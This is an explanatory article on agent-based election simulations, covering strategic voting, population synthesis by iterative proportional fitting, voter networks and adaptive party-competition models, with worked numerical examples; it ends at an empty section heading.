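# Agent-based simulation of elections: what multi-agent models of voting can and cannot show about collective decisions

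## What an election simulation contains and what it computes

An agent-based model is a computer model in which many agents each follow their own rules, and the program computes the overall result from their actions. In an election model, most agents represent voters, and some models also include agents for parties or candidates. The program gives every agent a starting state, lets the agents act in steps, and counts votes along the way. Researchers use the method to study how a collective decision results from many individual ones, especially when people react to one another before they vote.

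The method does not require a computer. The economist Thomas Schelling did the early work on his 1971 model of segregated neighbourhoods with coins and graph paper. Cheap computing made larger models practical in the 1990s, and *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 1999) listed voting among the social phenomena that such models had generated, along with traffic jams, epidemics and stock prices.

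### The parts of a model

Voter agents can be elaborate. *Staged Models for Interdisciplinary Research* (2016) describes a simulation of why people bother to vote, in which each agent has a social class, may have a partner, may be ill, and has a record of how many elections in a row it has voted in. An agent who votes in three consecutive elections acquires the habit of voting, and an agent who misses two in a row loses it. The agents act in an environment made up of a grid of households, workplaces, schools and places for other activities. Over the simulated years, agents are born, find partners, have children and die.

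Soutif, Adam and Bouveret (2021), in *Multi-agent simulation of voter's behaviour*, went nearly to the opposite extreme. Their voters have no households or neighbours, and the environment amounts to an opinion poll that everybody reads. They justify this simplicity by arguing that a richer model would be harder to build and interpret and would take more computation to run.

When parties are also agents, the simulation needs a rule for how they behave. *A Baseline ABM of Party Competition*, a chapter that builds on a 2005 article by the political scientist Michael Laver, describes the usual loop. Voters support the party closest to their views, party leaders adapt their policies to the support they see, voters reconsider, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

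One pass through such a loop is a time step, which has no fixed length in days or weeks of campaigning. Soutif and colleagues found no way to convert their iterations into days, so they ran the simulation for a long time and recorded the order in which the candidates settled.

### Preferences, ballots and the count

Simulated voters usually get their preferences from the spatial model of voting, which places voters and parties at points in a policy space and has voters prefer nearer parties. The simplest space is a line from left to right. The idea goes back to Harold Hotelling in 1929 and Duncan Black in 1948, and Anthony Downs made it the basis of a theory of party competition in 1957. Many models use more dimensions. Modeling Commons' *Party competition Ch7*, an online version of a model by Laver and Ernest Sergenti, uses two, which readers can interpret as economic policy and moral questions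 such as abortion and euthanasia. Soutif and colleagues used eleven, one for each candidate in the French presidential election of 2017.

A simulation then has to convert the distance between a voter and a candidate into a degree of liking. Soutif and colleagues tried two formulas for a candidate's value to a voter at distance *d*. The first is 1/*d*. The second is (*α* − *d*)/(1 + *d*)², where *α* is a tolerance, so a candidate further away than *α* has negative value and repels the voter. Under the second formula, some voters move away from all the candidates, and the modellers count them as abstaining. *Dynamic Parties and Social Turnout* (Fowler and Smirnov, 2005) instead derives turnout from people imitating those around them.

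The voting rule determines the winner from the ballots. Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Under two-round voting, which France uses to elect its president, if no candidate wins more than half the votes in the first round, the two leading candidates go on to a second.

A sincere voter names her favourite, while a strategic voter may name another candidate if her favourite has little chance and a vote for the other might still affect who wins. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) points out that plurality forces a trade-off between preference and the chance of improving the outcome, because voters can name only one candidate. Strategic voters' desertion of weak candidates is also the standard explanation of Duverger's law, the tendency of plurality elections to concentrate support on two candidates.

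### A hundred voters and one poll

In an example election, three candidates stand on a line from 0 to 100, with L at 20, C at 50 and R at 80. Of the 100 voters along the line, 35 are nearest to L, 25 to C and 40 to R. Among C's supporters, 18 are to the left of 50 and so prefer L to R, while the other 7 prefer R.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Sincere ballot | Ballot after the poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
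| 35 | L | C | L | L |
| 18 | C | L | C | L |
| 7 | C | R | C | R |
| 40 | R | C | R | R |

If everybody votes sincerely under plurality, R wins with 40 votes. Now suppose all hundred voters read an accurate poll before election day and reconsider at the same moment. C's supporters see their candidate ten votes behind L and fifteen behind R, so they switch to their second choices. L then wins by 53 to 47, although nobody's preferences have changed.

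*Trembling toward Duverger* (Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives a precise reason for this desertion. Its voters believe that the poll is almost right, but that each of the other ballots has a small probability *p* of going to a different candidate. These errors exist only in the voters' beliefs. Each voter then considers the most likely situations in which her own ballot would affect the result.

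Suppose a supporter of C prefers L to R. Without her ballot, the poll shows 40 votes for R, 35 for L and 24 for C. If two R ballots change to L, R leads L by 38 to 37, and her vote for L forces a tie. A vote for C can force a tie only if at least nine of the other ballots change. Two changes have a probability of the order of *p*² and nine of the order of *p*⁹, so when *p* is small she decides between L and R and votes for L.

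Weigel and colleagues prove that the result also lasts. If voters start out sincere and both leaders are at least four votes ahead of everybody else, one simultaneous revision moves each voter to the leader she prefers, and after that no voter wants to switch. L leads C by ten votes, which meets this condition. The outcome is the same as in a two-round election with sincere voters, where R's 40 votes fall short of a majority in the first round and L beats R by 53 to 47 in the second.

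C would beat R by 60 to 40 and L by 65 to 35 in two-candidate races, but comes last in the sincere count and has no votes after the poll.

### Why modellers run the program many times

Soutif and colleagues noticed in their French data that some people kept supporting candidates with no prospect of winning, perhaps in protest or out of attachment. In the example, if C's supporters on both sides desert at the same rate, L overtakes R only when that rate exceeds 5/11, about 45 per cent.

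Suppose that each of C's 25 supporters independently deserts with a probability of one half. The program now has to draw random numbers, and each run produces one possible election. Over a great many runs, L wins half, R wins a little over a third, and about 15 per cent end in a tie. The useful output is this distribution, because a researcher can learn almost nothing from a single run.

Epstein therefore judges each candidate rule by where the true history falls among a large number of simulated histories, each generated from that rule with its own random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random draws). By this standard, a rule that puts the true history near the average explains more than one that puts it in the tail.

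### Emergence

Some collective results are plain sums. R's 40 sincere votes are the total of 40 fixed ballots, which do not depend on who knows whom or what anyone has read. Other results are emergent, meaning that they follow from the agents' rules and interactions but are not written into any of the rules. L's victory with 53 votes is emergent because each voter's rule is only to back whichever of the two leaders she prefers, and who the leaders are depends on everyone else.

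If seven of L's supporters come to prefer C, the poll shows 40 for R, 32 for C and 28 for L. This time L's remaining supporters desert to C, which wins by 60 to 40. The original 25 supporters of C have the same preferences and follow the same rule as before, but now they vote for C. Changing seven people's preferences has changed sixty ballots, whereas with fixed votes it would have changed only seven.

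"Emergent" has looser and stricter meanings in the literature. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, treats a result as emergent when the whole is more than the sum of its parts, which includes any result that depends on how the parts are organised. The number of seats each party wins in a parliament would then be emergent even if no voter ever influenced another, because a less popular party can win more seats if its supporters live in the right places, as Mitra (2022) notes in *Agent-based Simulation of District-based Elections*. Epstein uses the word for what arises from the *local* interaction of agents, which strictly excludes the effects of a poll that everybody sees. A philosophical definition reserves it for results that only a step-by-step simulation can reveal, which excludes the result of the hundred voters because it can be worked out by hand.

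Epstein also insists that simulations aren't mysterious, since every run is a deduction from the program's rules and starting values. This includes runs with random draws, because computers generate those draws by a fixed procedure.

### Influence, starting values and tests

The poll in the example is a global effect, an influence that reaches every agent in the same form, as a national scandal does. A local interaction occurs between particular agents, such as relatives, neighbours or workmates. If one of the hundred voters supports C and hears only from friends, most of whom also support C, that voter may never learn that C is in third place.

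Initialisation means setting the agents' starting characteristics, positions and contacts before the first step. In the example, the starting values are groups of 35, 25 and 40 voters, with C's 25 supporters split 18 to 7. Modellers can take such values from data or draw them at random, as in Iznogoud, a French teaching simulation. Soutif and colleagues objected that random voters make comparison with any real election impossible, and they started each simulated voter with the marks a real respondent had given the eleven candidates.

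Calibration means adjusting a model's free parameters until its output matches known data. The probability that a supporter of C deserts is one such parameter, and a researcher could tune it until the simulated totals equalled those of a past election. Mitra does something similar for elections in India and the United States with Approximate Bayesian Computation, which tries many parameter values and keeps those whose simulated results are close to the real ones.

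Validation means testing a model against evidence that nobody used to build or adjust it. The election used to set the desertion probability cannot test the model, because the model was adjusted to match it. A different election could, as could a survey asking C's former supporters whom they voted for instead. Such tests vary in severity, but even a model that passes one is, in Epstein's terms, only a candidate explanation, because different mechanisms may produce the same result (equifinality). For example, the result would also be 53 to 47 if C had withdrawn from the race.

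### Polls, regression forecasts and equilibrium proofs

An opinion poll asks a sample of real people how they would vote, so it measures voting intentions at the time it is taken. The poll in the example is accurate but shows the eventual loser ahead, because publishing it changes how some people vote. A simulation has no real respondents, unless its agents are initialised with data from them. However, a researcher can rerun it without the poll, or with a false one, and compare the results.

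A regression forecast fits an equation to past elections, for instance one that links the governing party's share of the vote to economic growth, and then applies it to this year's figures. The equation need not represent individual voters, and it may forecast well without showing how the result comes about. Conversely, Epstein notes that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but does not predict when they will strike.

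An equilibrium proof shows that a pattern of votes is stable, meaning that no voter would gain by changing her ballot alone. This condition is easy to meet in a large electorate. If all hundred voters in the example voted for R, none of them could change the result alone, so the pattern would be an equilibrium even though 60 of them prefer C to R. Epstein objects that such a proof explains why a pattern persists once it exists, but not how voters arrived at it. An agent-based model starts from a specified set of votes, here sincere ballots, and computes how they change from there.

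Sometimes the votes never settle. Weigel and colleagues describe an election with four voters in which two support A, one supports B and one supports C, and the last two both like A least. The supporter of B sees that one more vote would bring C level with A, and the supporter of C sees the same about B. Each switches to the other's candidate at the same time, so the count stays at two, one and one, and they switch back and forth forever. This happens partly because they move simultaneously. When voters revise one at a time, plurality voting settles, a result that *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024) credits to Meir and colleagues in 2010. The order in which agents act is therefore a modelling assumption, just as their preferences are.

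In larger electorates such failures are rare. Weigel and colleagues show that if voters start out sincere and their preferences are independent random draws, the chance that one revision fails to settle the matter shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of voters. Their proof covers the path of every election that meets its conditions, whereas a simulation covers only the cases that have been run. But the conditions are narrow, because all voters must read the same accurate poll and reason in the same way. When voters have households, habits and friends with different information, such a theorem is much harder to prove, and running the model is often the only practical way to find out what its assumptions imply.

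## Giving simulated voters and candidates real characteristics

The hundred voters in the example election had invented preferences. To study a real electorate, a researcher can draw voters from a mathematical distribution, build them from census totals, copy survey respondents, or draw them from a table that counts each type of person in the population. She also has to give the parties positions and, if voters influence one another, decide which voters are in contact.

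### Drawing voters from an assumed distribution

Randomly generated voters require no data. *Simulating Party Competition in Dynamic Voter Distributions* (Geyer and Mellacher, 2024) starts every voter and party at a random point in a square policy space, with all points equally likely. This suits the paper's general question of how parties fare when voters change their minds, because the answer shouldn't depend on one country's history.

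The shape of the distribution is then an assumption. Only about a fifth of the voters in that square start within a quarter of a side length of the centre, whereas survey respondents usually cluster towards the middle of a left–right scale. The program also draws the two coordinates independently, so a voter's position on one axis is unrelated to her position on the other.

The influence of a voter's starting position depends on how the model updates it. In each period of Geyer and Mellacher's model, a voter takes a fraction *α* of her new position from like-minded voters, a fraction *β* from the party she supports, and the remaining 1 − *α* − *β* from her old position. If *α* and *β* were both 0.1, the direct weight of her starting position would fall to about a tenth after ten periods. But her starting position would still matter indirectly, because it determines which voters and which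 party influence her first.

An assumed distribution of voter preferences can include social groups. In one of Mitra's models, each elector belongs to a community, and communities tend to cluster in particular districts. The program draws a score for how much the elector likes each party from a normal distribution centred on −1, 0 or 1, depending on whether the community's relation to that party is bad, neutral or good. In this version the program also sets those relations at random, so the communities don't represent any actual caste, class or religion.

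### Why census totals are not enough

A census office typically publishes how many people live in rural areas and how many have a degree, but it may not publish how many rural people have a degree, at least for small areas. A modeller who has only the totals might assign the two characteristics to each simulated voter independently, in effect assuming that they are unrelated.

Suppose half of the voters are rural, half lack a degree, and party A wins 80 per cent of rural non-graduates and 40 per cent of everyone else. Here are two electorates of 100 voters that fit these totals.

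| Type of voter | Share voting for A | Unrelated: voters | Unrelated: votes for A | Related: voters | Related: votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, no degree | 80% | 25 | 20 | 40 | 32 |
| Rural, degree | 40% | 25 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Urban, no degree | 40% | 25 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Urban, degree | 40% | 25 | 10 | 40 | 16 |
| All | | 100 | 50 | 100 | 56 |

A gets 50 per cent of the vote in one electorate and 56 per cent in the other, although both contain 50 rural voters and 50 non-graduates, and each type of voter behaves the same way in both. If *n* of the 100 voters are rural non-graduates, A gets 40 + 0.4*n* votes. With these totals, *n* could be anything from 0 to 50, so A's share could be anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent.

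The totals are not enough in this example because living in the country makes a difference only to people without a degree. If living in the country and lacking a degree each added ten points to A's support, whoever the voter was, A would get 50 per cent in both electorates and the totals would be enough.

### Iterative proportional fitting

The usual remedy combines the census totals with a survey that records both characteristics for each person. The statisticians W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published the standard method, iterative proportional fitting, in 1940. It starts with a table that, as *How Iterative Proportional Fitting (IPF) Works* explains, counts the survey respondents who share each combination of characteristics. It then scales the rows and columns in turn until their totals match the census.

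Suppose a survey of 160 people reached 40 rural non-graduates, 15 rural graduates, 15 urban non-graduates and 90 urban graduates. It should have reached 80 rural people and 80 non-graduates, but it reached only 55 of each. The modeller wants a table of 100 voters, 50 of them rural and 50 without a degree.

She first corrects the place of residence by multiplying both rural cells by 50/55 and both urban cells by 50/105, which gives 50 rural and 50 urban voters. The table now has 43.5 non-graduates, so she multiplies the two non-graduate cells by 50/43.5 and the two graduate cells by 50/56.5. This corrects education but changes the number of rural voters to 53.9. She repeats the two steps, and the errors shrink each time.

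| Stage | Rural, no degree | Rural, degree | Urban, no degree | Urban, degree | All rural | All without degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 40 | 15 | 15 | 90 | 55 | 55 |
| Residence corrected | 36.4 | 13.6 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 50 | 43.5 |
| Education corrected | 41.8 | 12.1 | 8.2 | 37.9 | 53.9 | 50 |
| Residence again | 38.8 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 41.1 | 50 | 47.7 |
| Education again | 40.7 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 39.3 | 51.4 | 50 |
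| Limit | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

The procedure converges to the second of the two electorates above, in which A gets 56 per cent. According to Real Statistics' *Two-way contingency tables*, it can converge only if the two sets of targets have the same sum, and here both add up to 100.

Scaling the survey table to match the census totals does not change its odds ratio, which is the number of rural non-graduates times the number of urban graduates, divided by the product of the other two cells. The odds ratio is 40 × 90 / (15 × 15) = 16 in the survey and 40 × 40 / (10 × 10) = 16 in the final table. It stays the same because scaling a row or a column multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same number. The final table therefore takes its totals from the census and the relationship between education and where voters live from the survey. If the modeller had started with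 the same number in every cell, the odds ratio would have been 1, and the procedure would have returned 25 voters per cell.

The method therefore assumes that the relationship in the starting table also holds in the target population. In a census example from SAS's *General Statistics Examples*, the starting table is last year's full breakdown of the population by age and marital status, and researchers know only the separate totals for this year. The assumption seems safe over a year. It is riskier when a modeller fits one national survey to hundreds of districts, since the link between education and rural life may differ between a mountain valley and the outskirts of a city.

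Empty cells cause a separate problem, because fitting multiplies the value in each cell and a zero stays zero. If the survey had reached no urban non-graduates, the fitted electorate would contain none either. All 50 non-graduates would be rural, and A would get 60 per cent.

An election model that includes families, such as one in which partners influence each other's turnout, must also match the totals for both people and households. Weights that produce the right number of people of each age can still produce the wrong number of single-person households. Pritchard and Miller, in *Advances in Population Synthesis*, address this problem in transport and land-use models by fitting both sets of totals at the same time.

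### Copying survey respondents

A modeller can also turn each survey respondent into a simulated voter, as Soutif and colleagues did with French voters' marks for the candidates. This requires individual records from a single survey that covers every characteristic the model uses, but it keeps each person's real combination of opinions, education and past votes.

This assumes that the people who answered resemble those who didn't. If the modeller copies the 160 respondents as they stand, A gets 32 votes from the 40 rural non-graduates and 48 from the other 120 people, which is 50 per cent of the total. Weighting the respondents to match the fitted table corrects this. To build an electorate of 10,000, she would make 100 copies of each rural non-graduate, about 67 of each rural graduate and urban non-graduate, and about 44 of each urban graduate, which again gives A 56 per cent.

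Heavy copying may repeat one respondent's odd combination of views a hundred times. *An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design* (2025) instead treats survey answers as distributions from which the program draws each agent's starting attitudes. This avoids identical copies, but if the program draws each attitude separately, it loses the combinations of views that made the survey valuable.

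### Drawing from a table of population cells

A poststratification frame is a table with a cell for every combination of the chosen characteristics, showing the number of people in each. The name comes from survey statistics, where researchers estimate opinion within each cell and then weight the cells by their true size. A simulation picks cells in proportion to their counts and creates a voter with the characteristics of each cell it picks. For the example election, the frame would have four cells, with counts of 40, 10, 10 and 40.

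Real frames are much larger. Two sexes, four age groups, four levels of education and Austria's nine provinces make 288 cells. A survey of 1,000 people would average three or four respondents per cell and leave many cells empty. The counts therefore have to come from census microdata or a population register, or from iterative proportional fitting where no full table exists.

The frame contains no opinions, so the modeller has to add a rule that gives each type of voter a probability of choosing each party, perhaps derived from past results. *ElectionSim* (2024) has language models play the voters instead. Either way, characteristics missing from the frame have no systematic effect on the simulated vote. If churchgoers vote differently from their neighbours and the frame leaves out religion, the model can represent the two groups' average but cannot show what happens when churchgoing declines.

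The frame must also match the electorate. Comparative Study of Electoral Systems' *Module 6* (2025) records that the Austrian survey for the 2024 parliamentary election covered citizens who were at least 16 on election day. A census of adult residents would include foreigners who can't vote and leave out sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds who can.

### Placing the parties

In the example election, the modeler placed L at 20, C at 50 and R at 80 by hand. This is common in theoretical models and harmless for studying a mechanism, but in a simulation of a real election the chosen positions can determine which party wins.

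If the modeller had put R at 70, the point halfway between L and R would move from 50 to 45, and any of C's supporters between 45 and 50 would prefer R to L. L won by 53 to 47 after the poll because 18 of C's supporters switched to it. If four of those 18 were between 45 and 50, R would win by 51 to 49, even though every voter's position would be the same.

Expert surveys replace the modeller's judgement with the average of many specialists' judgements. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists place European parties on numbered scales, for example from left to right on the economy or from opposition to support for European integration. The survey has more than 400 contributors, according to the polling website PolitPro. Such a survey covers small parties and many issues, and the spread of answers shows how much the experts disagree.

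Averaging doesn't make experts' ratings comparable with voters'. A voter who rates herself a 7 on immigration and a professor who rates a party a 7 may mean different things by it, yet in the model the distance between voter and party is zero. Modellers therefore look for issues on which both groups answered similar questions. They also have to assume that voters see the parties roughly where the experts do, which is doubtful for people who pay little attention to politics.

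Manifestos offer evidence from the parties themselves, including for elections held long before expert surveys began. Coders assign each sentence to a topic, and a common left–right score is the percentage of right-wing sentences minus the percentage of left-wing ones. A manifesto of 1,000 sentences with 300 right-wing and 200 left-wing scores 30 − 20 = 10. If the party adds another 1,000 sentences on neutral subjects, its score falls to 5, although its views haven't changed. The score measures emphasis as well as position, so a modeller who uses it to place parties on a left–right scale has to assume that emphasis corresponds to position.

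### The Austrian model

The EU-funded research project Populism and Civic Engagement (PaCE) produced a simulation of Austria that combines voters based on survey data with parties positioned by experts. Meyer (2020) published the first version as *PaCE Austria Pilot Model* and explained that Austria was chosen because it has an established populist party, the Freedom Party, which has been in government.

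The project treats voters, parties and the media as one system, in which the media may change an issue's salience, or how much it matters to people. Meyer's pilot includes voters and parties but not yet the media.

The fuller model bases its voters on the Austrian National Election Study (AUTNES), which a research group at the University of Vienna has run since 2009. It uses data from the 2013 parliamentary election, when the researchers interviewed people before and after the vote. The party positions come from the 2014 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, so the experts gave their answers a year after the voters did.

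The modellers then run what-if scenarios in which they keep the same electorate but change the strategy voters use to pick a party, to see how the election result would change. In an invented example, a voter stands at 8 out of 10 on immigration and 3 on the economy, and cares most about immigration. Party P is at 7 and 8, and party Q is at 5 and 3. If she adds up the distances, P is 6 away and Q is 3 away, so she votes for Q. If she looks only at immigration, she votes for P. Her opinions and the parties' positions are the same in both cases, so a survey of opinions can't show which party she will choose.

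The scenarios therefore show how the result would change if Austrians decided differently, but not how they actually decide. A modeller can investigate that using the post-election interviews, which record how respondents voted, by checking whether a strategy assigns each person to the party they chose. This is a harder test than matching the national vote shares, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

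The survey used to create simulated voters may also introduce error. *The Political Geography of Austrian Elections*, a description of a planned research project, points out that election surveys typically don't systematically consider whether respondents live in the city or the country when choosing them. Yet left-wing and liberal parties win in Austria's urban centres, while conservative and radical-right parties dominate rural areas. Simulated voters copied from such a survey could repeat the error of the 160 respondents, and a six-point error can be larger than the effect of a what-if scenario. If the survey recorded where respondents live, weighting them to census figures would reduce this risk.

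The PaCE team built the model as a reference case for other countries and intended it to cover political crises and shifts in party policy too. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the project produced a simulation tool for exploring how voters' attitudes, the salience of issues and the parties change together.

### Who talks to whom

Even a perfect survey would leave out most of the contacts between voters. If a survey sampled 1,000 of Austria's roughly six million voters, and each voter regularly discussed politics with five others, the sample would contain on average fewer than one pair who discussed politics with each other. Interviewers can ask respondents to describe their friends, but those answers are second-hand, and the friends' own friends remain unknown.

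Most modellers therefore generate the contacts. *Modelling Surveys Effects in Political Competitions* (2017), for example, puts its voters on a small-world network, a type that Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz described in 1998. To build one, the program places 1,000 voters in a ring and links each to her ten nearest neighbours. At this stage, two thirds of the possible links between a voter's contacts exist, and the average distance between two voters is about 50 steps. The program then redirects one link in ten to a random voter. About half of the possible links between a voter's contacts still exist, but the average distance falls to around five steps. Real social networks also combine tight circles with short paths.

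The recipe for building the network does not determine which voters are linked to each other. If the program places voters at random, a typical voter's contacts are as politically mixed as the whole country. If it places them by opinion, most voters hear only from people who agree with them. Both networks have the same number of links, tight circles and short paths, so a modeller could match all the published statistics of a real network and still give voters contacts whose politics differ from those of real voters' contacts.

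The choice of whom simulated voters talk to can change the result of the election. Clough (2007), in *Talking locally and voting globally*, simulated plurality elections in which voters learn about the candidates' chances from their contacts. Without polls, voters with politically mixed contacts were more likely to converge on two parties than voters whose contacts agreed with them. If a model assumes mixed contacts, a two-party result is therefore partly a product of that assumption.

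Some models do not use a fixed network. Geyer and Mellacher let every voter respond to the average position of all voters within a certain ideological distance, so strangers with similar views influence each other, while a married couple with very different views do not. Mitra lets electors respond to the average opinion of their whole district. In *A Complex Model of Voter Turnout*, from the Computational Model Library, the starting population comes from household data, and contacts form and change during the run.

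Better data on contacts would help, but would not show how strongly people influence one another. Friends may vote alike because one persuaded the other, or because they became friends through views they already shared, which sociologists call homophily. Fowler, Heaney and colleagues discuss this problem, along with errors in measuring contacts, in *Causality in Political Networks* (2009). Separating the two explanations requires observing both friendships and opinions repeatedly. Mepham did so for groups of Swiss students in a doctoral thesis, using a statistical model that estimates how students choose friends and how friends change each other's attitudes.

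Researchers can measure contacts and influence in a student cohort because they can question nearly everyone in it. They can't do this for a national electorate, so most election models assume both who talks to whom and how strongly they influence each other. A correct vote total doesn't test these assumptions separately, since weak influence among like-minded friends and strong influence among mixed ones may produce the same count. A modeller can, however, run the same voters on several different networks. If the winner changes, the result depends on the choice of network, which nobody has observed.

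## Simulated parties that search for votes

The party positions in the Austrian model come from experts. In an older line of work, the simulated parties look for positions themselves. The modeller invents the voters instead of using election data, gives each party a rule for changing its platform (its position on every issue), and runs a long series of elections. Political scientists turned to this method largely because the mathematical theory of party competition gives a clear answer only in the simplest case.

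### Where equilibrium theory runs out

In the simplest case, two parties compete on a line and every voter supports the nearer one. The median voter, who has as many people to her left as to her right, then decides the election. If 101 voters stand at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100, the median voter is at 50. A party at 50 facing a party at 60 is nearer to everyone from 0 to 54, which is a majority. The party at 60 gains votes by moving toward 50, and both parties end up there.

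This no longer holds with a third party, because some party can always gain votes by moving. Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and all three parties stand at 50 with a third of the vote each. One of them moves to 52 and wins everyone above 51, or 49 per cent. One of the two still at 50 then moves to 48 and wins everyone below 49, which leaves the party at 50 with 2 per cent. That party moves to 47 and wins 47.5 per cent, which leaves the party at 48 with 2.5 per cent.

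Adding a second policy issue complicates competition even between two parties. The table shows three voters with ideal positions on two issues and three possible platforms. Each entry is the squared distance from voter to platform, so each voter prefers the platform with the lowest number.

| Platform | Anna (0, 0) | Ben (10, 0) | Carla (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (3, 3) | 18 | 58 | 58 |
| Y (4, 4) | 32 | 52 | 52 |
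| Z (5, 0) | 25 | 25 | 125 |

Ben and Carla prefer Y to X, Anna and Ben prefer Z to Y, and Anna and Carla prefer X to Z. Whichever platform one party adopts, the other can beat it. Kollman, Miller and Page (1993), in *Political Parties and Electoral Landscapes*, cite two theorems that imply this is the normal case. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that with several issues, a stable platform exists only if voters' positions are symmetric around it, which is a severe restriction. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that, under quite general conditions, chains of majority votes like the one above can run through the entire policy space. A fully informed challenger could then always defeat the incumbent, and platforms would never settle, whereas real two-party systems appear much more stable.

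### Parties that know voters only through polls

Ken Kollman, John Miller and Scott Page suspected that the problem was the assumption that parties are fully informed. *Adaptive Parties in Spatial Elections* (1992) simulates parties that learn about voters only from polls and improve their platforms by trial and error. Some care only about winning, while others also have an ideology.

The 1993 paper, which became a journal article in 1998, uses the same kind of model. It has 2,501 voters and ten issues with nine possible positions each, so about 3.5 billion platforms are possible. Each voter has an ideal position *x* and a strength *s* of 0, 1 or 2 on every issue, and her dissatisfaction with a platform *y* is the sum of *s*(*x* − *y*)² over the issues. If her ideal position is 3 on one issue, with strength 2, and 5 on another, with strength 1, her dissatisfaction is 2 + 4 = 6 with a platform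 of 4 and 7, and 8 + 0 = 8 with a platform of 5 and 5, so she votes for the first.

Both parties start with random platforms. During the campaign, the incumbent keeps its platform fixed while the challenger tests variations of its platform, each on a random sample of 251 voters. The challenger then runs on the best platform it has found. The winner keeps its platform as the incumbent in the next election, and the loser searches again.

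Kollman and colleagues gave the challenger three different ways to search:

- A hill-climbing party tries one nearby platform at a time and moves whenever the poll improves, like a campaign fine-tuning its candidate with focus groups.
- A party using random search tests a batch of platforms near its present one and picks the best, as if choosing among volunteers.
- A genetic algorithm keeps a whole population of platforms, copies the ones that poll well, swaps positions between them and now and then changes a position at random. The modellers compare it to an internal party debate with primaries.

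All three lead to moderate platforms. By the fourth election, the winning platforms were in the top 1 per cent of all platforms on a measure of closeness to voters' overall preferences. The two parties stayed some distance apart and kept moving around the moderate region.

The challenger's chances of winning also fell, from nearly 100 per cent in the first election to about 25 per cent by the tenth. McKelvey's theorem guarantees that a winning platform exists among the 3.5 billion, but a party that can test only 40 of them, all close to its current platform, will often miss it. The incumbents' advantage therefore emerges from the challenger's limited search.

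### Rugged landscapes

Kollman and colleagues explain why the search is harder in some electorates than in others by picturing the challenger's options as a landscape. Each point is a platform, and its height is the share of the vote it would win against the incumbent. A challenger who keeps making small changes that gain votes will reach the highest point from anywhere if the landscape is smooth with one peak, but can get stuck on a lower peak if it is rugged, because every small change from there loses votes.

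The shape of the landscape depends on which issues voters feel strongly about. In "centrist" electorates, voters care most about the issues on which they hold moderate views, so the areas where they would support the challenger overlap in the centre. "Extremist" voters care most about the issues on which they hold extreme views, as campaigners on abortion or gun control do, which produces scattered high ground near the corners.

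The modellers measured ruggedness by counting how often a position on a single issue is a local peak or trough when the rest of the platform stays the same. Centrist electorates gave the smoothest landscapes, and the most rugged came from electorates in which how much voters cared about an issue was unrelated to their position on it. Parties in centrist electorates converged fastest and ended closest together. On rugged landscapes, parties stayed further apart and their starting positions mattered more. The genetic algorithm performed best on these landscapes, and random search often beat hill-climbing because it explores more widely before settling on a platform.

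The paper's measurements show smoother landscapes when voters' views are similar across issues, but according to its closing discussion, such voters make landscapes more rugged and convergence slower. The difference in ruggedness between centrist voters and the rest is better supported, since it is the only one that was statistically significant.

Even the extremist electorates produced fairly moderate parties within a few elections. Kollman and colleagues conclude that it may be a mistake to infer that voters are moderate because both parties are.

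### Laver's rules

Real party systems often have more than two parties, and their leaders don't all think alike. Laver (2005), in *Policy and the Dynamics of Political Competition*, put several parties in a two-dimensional policy space and gave them different rules of thumb.

| Rule | What the party looks at | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker | Nothing | Stays where it is |
| Aggregator | The average position of its current supporters | Moves towards that average |
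| Hunter | Whether its last move gained votes | Repeats the move if so, otherwise tries another direction |
| Predator | The position of the largest party | Moves towards it, or stays put if it is the largest itself |

None of the parties has data on how voters are spread across the space. The Aggregator needs data only on its own supporters, and the Hunter needs only two vote totals. Laver and Sergenti's program on Modeling Commons gives each moving party a speed, the furthest it can move in one step.

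An Aggregator at (10, 10) with a speed of 1 might have four supporters, at (11, 13), (12, 15), (14, 12) and (15, 16). Their average position is (13, 14), which is 5 units away, so the party moves one unit towards it, to (10.6, 10.8). All voters then reconsider, some may leave or join the party, and it computes a new average. Geyer and Mellacher point out that an Aggregator that loses its right-most supporters to a rival on the right responds by moving left, because its remaining supporters are further to the left.

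For example, a Hunter in an electorate of 1,000 moves one unit east from (4, 0) to (5, 0), and its support rises from 205 to 225. Because it gained votes, it takes another step east to (6, 0), where its support drops to 218. It must now turn back, so the program draws a random direction from the half of the compass behind it. If the draw is 30 degrees west of due south, the party lands on (5.5, −0.87). A Hunter has no memory of its best position, so it compares its support there with 218, the latest figure, and not with the earlier 225. If it gets 220, it treats the move as a success and carries on in the same direction.

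### Winning votes and pleasing voters

With fixed voters, the Hunter wins many votes despite its poor memory. When Geyer and Mellacher reran Laver's set-up with voters spread evenly over a square, Hunters and Aggregators almost tied for first place, with Stickers and Predators far behind. The Predator does badly because when it arrives next to the largest party, the two share the same voters and a third party wins.

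However, a party can win more votes by moving to a position that leaves voters as a whole worse represented. Researchers in this tradition measure how badly a party system represents its voters by the average squared distance from each voter to the nearest party, which they call voter misery. Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and two parties stand at 25 and 75. Each gets half the vote, and misery is 208. If the left-hand party moves to 45, it wins everyone up to 60, a gain of ten percentage points, but misery rises to 378.

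Aggregators do well by this measure partly because the average position of a group is the point with the smallest total squared distance to its members. Each time an Aggregator moves towards its supporters' average, their misery falls, and it falls again when voters switch to a nearer party. If every party is an Aggregator and voters' positions are fixed, misery can never rise from one step to the next. Statisticians use the same two steps, called *k*-means, to sort data into clusters. A finding that Aggregators represent voters well in parliament therefore follows almost directly from the rule and the measure.

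### Parties that are born and die

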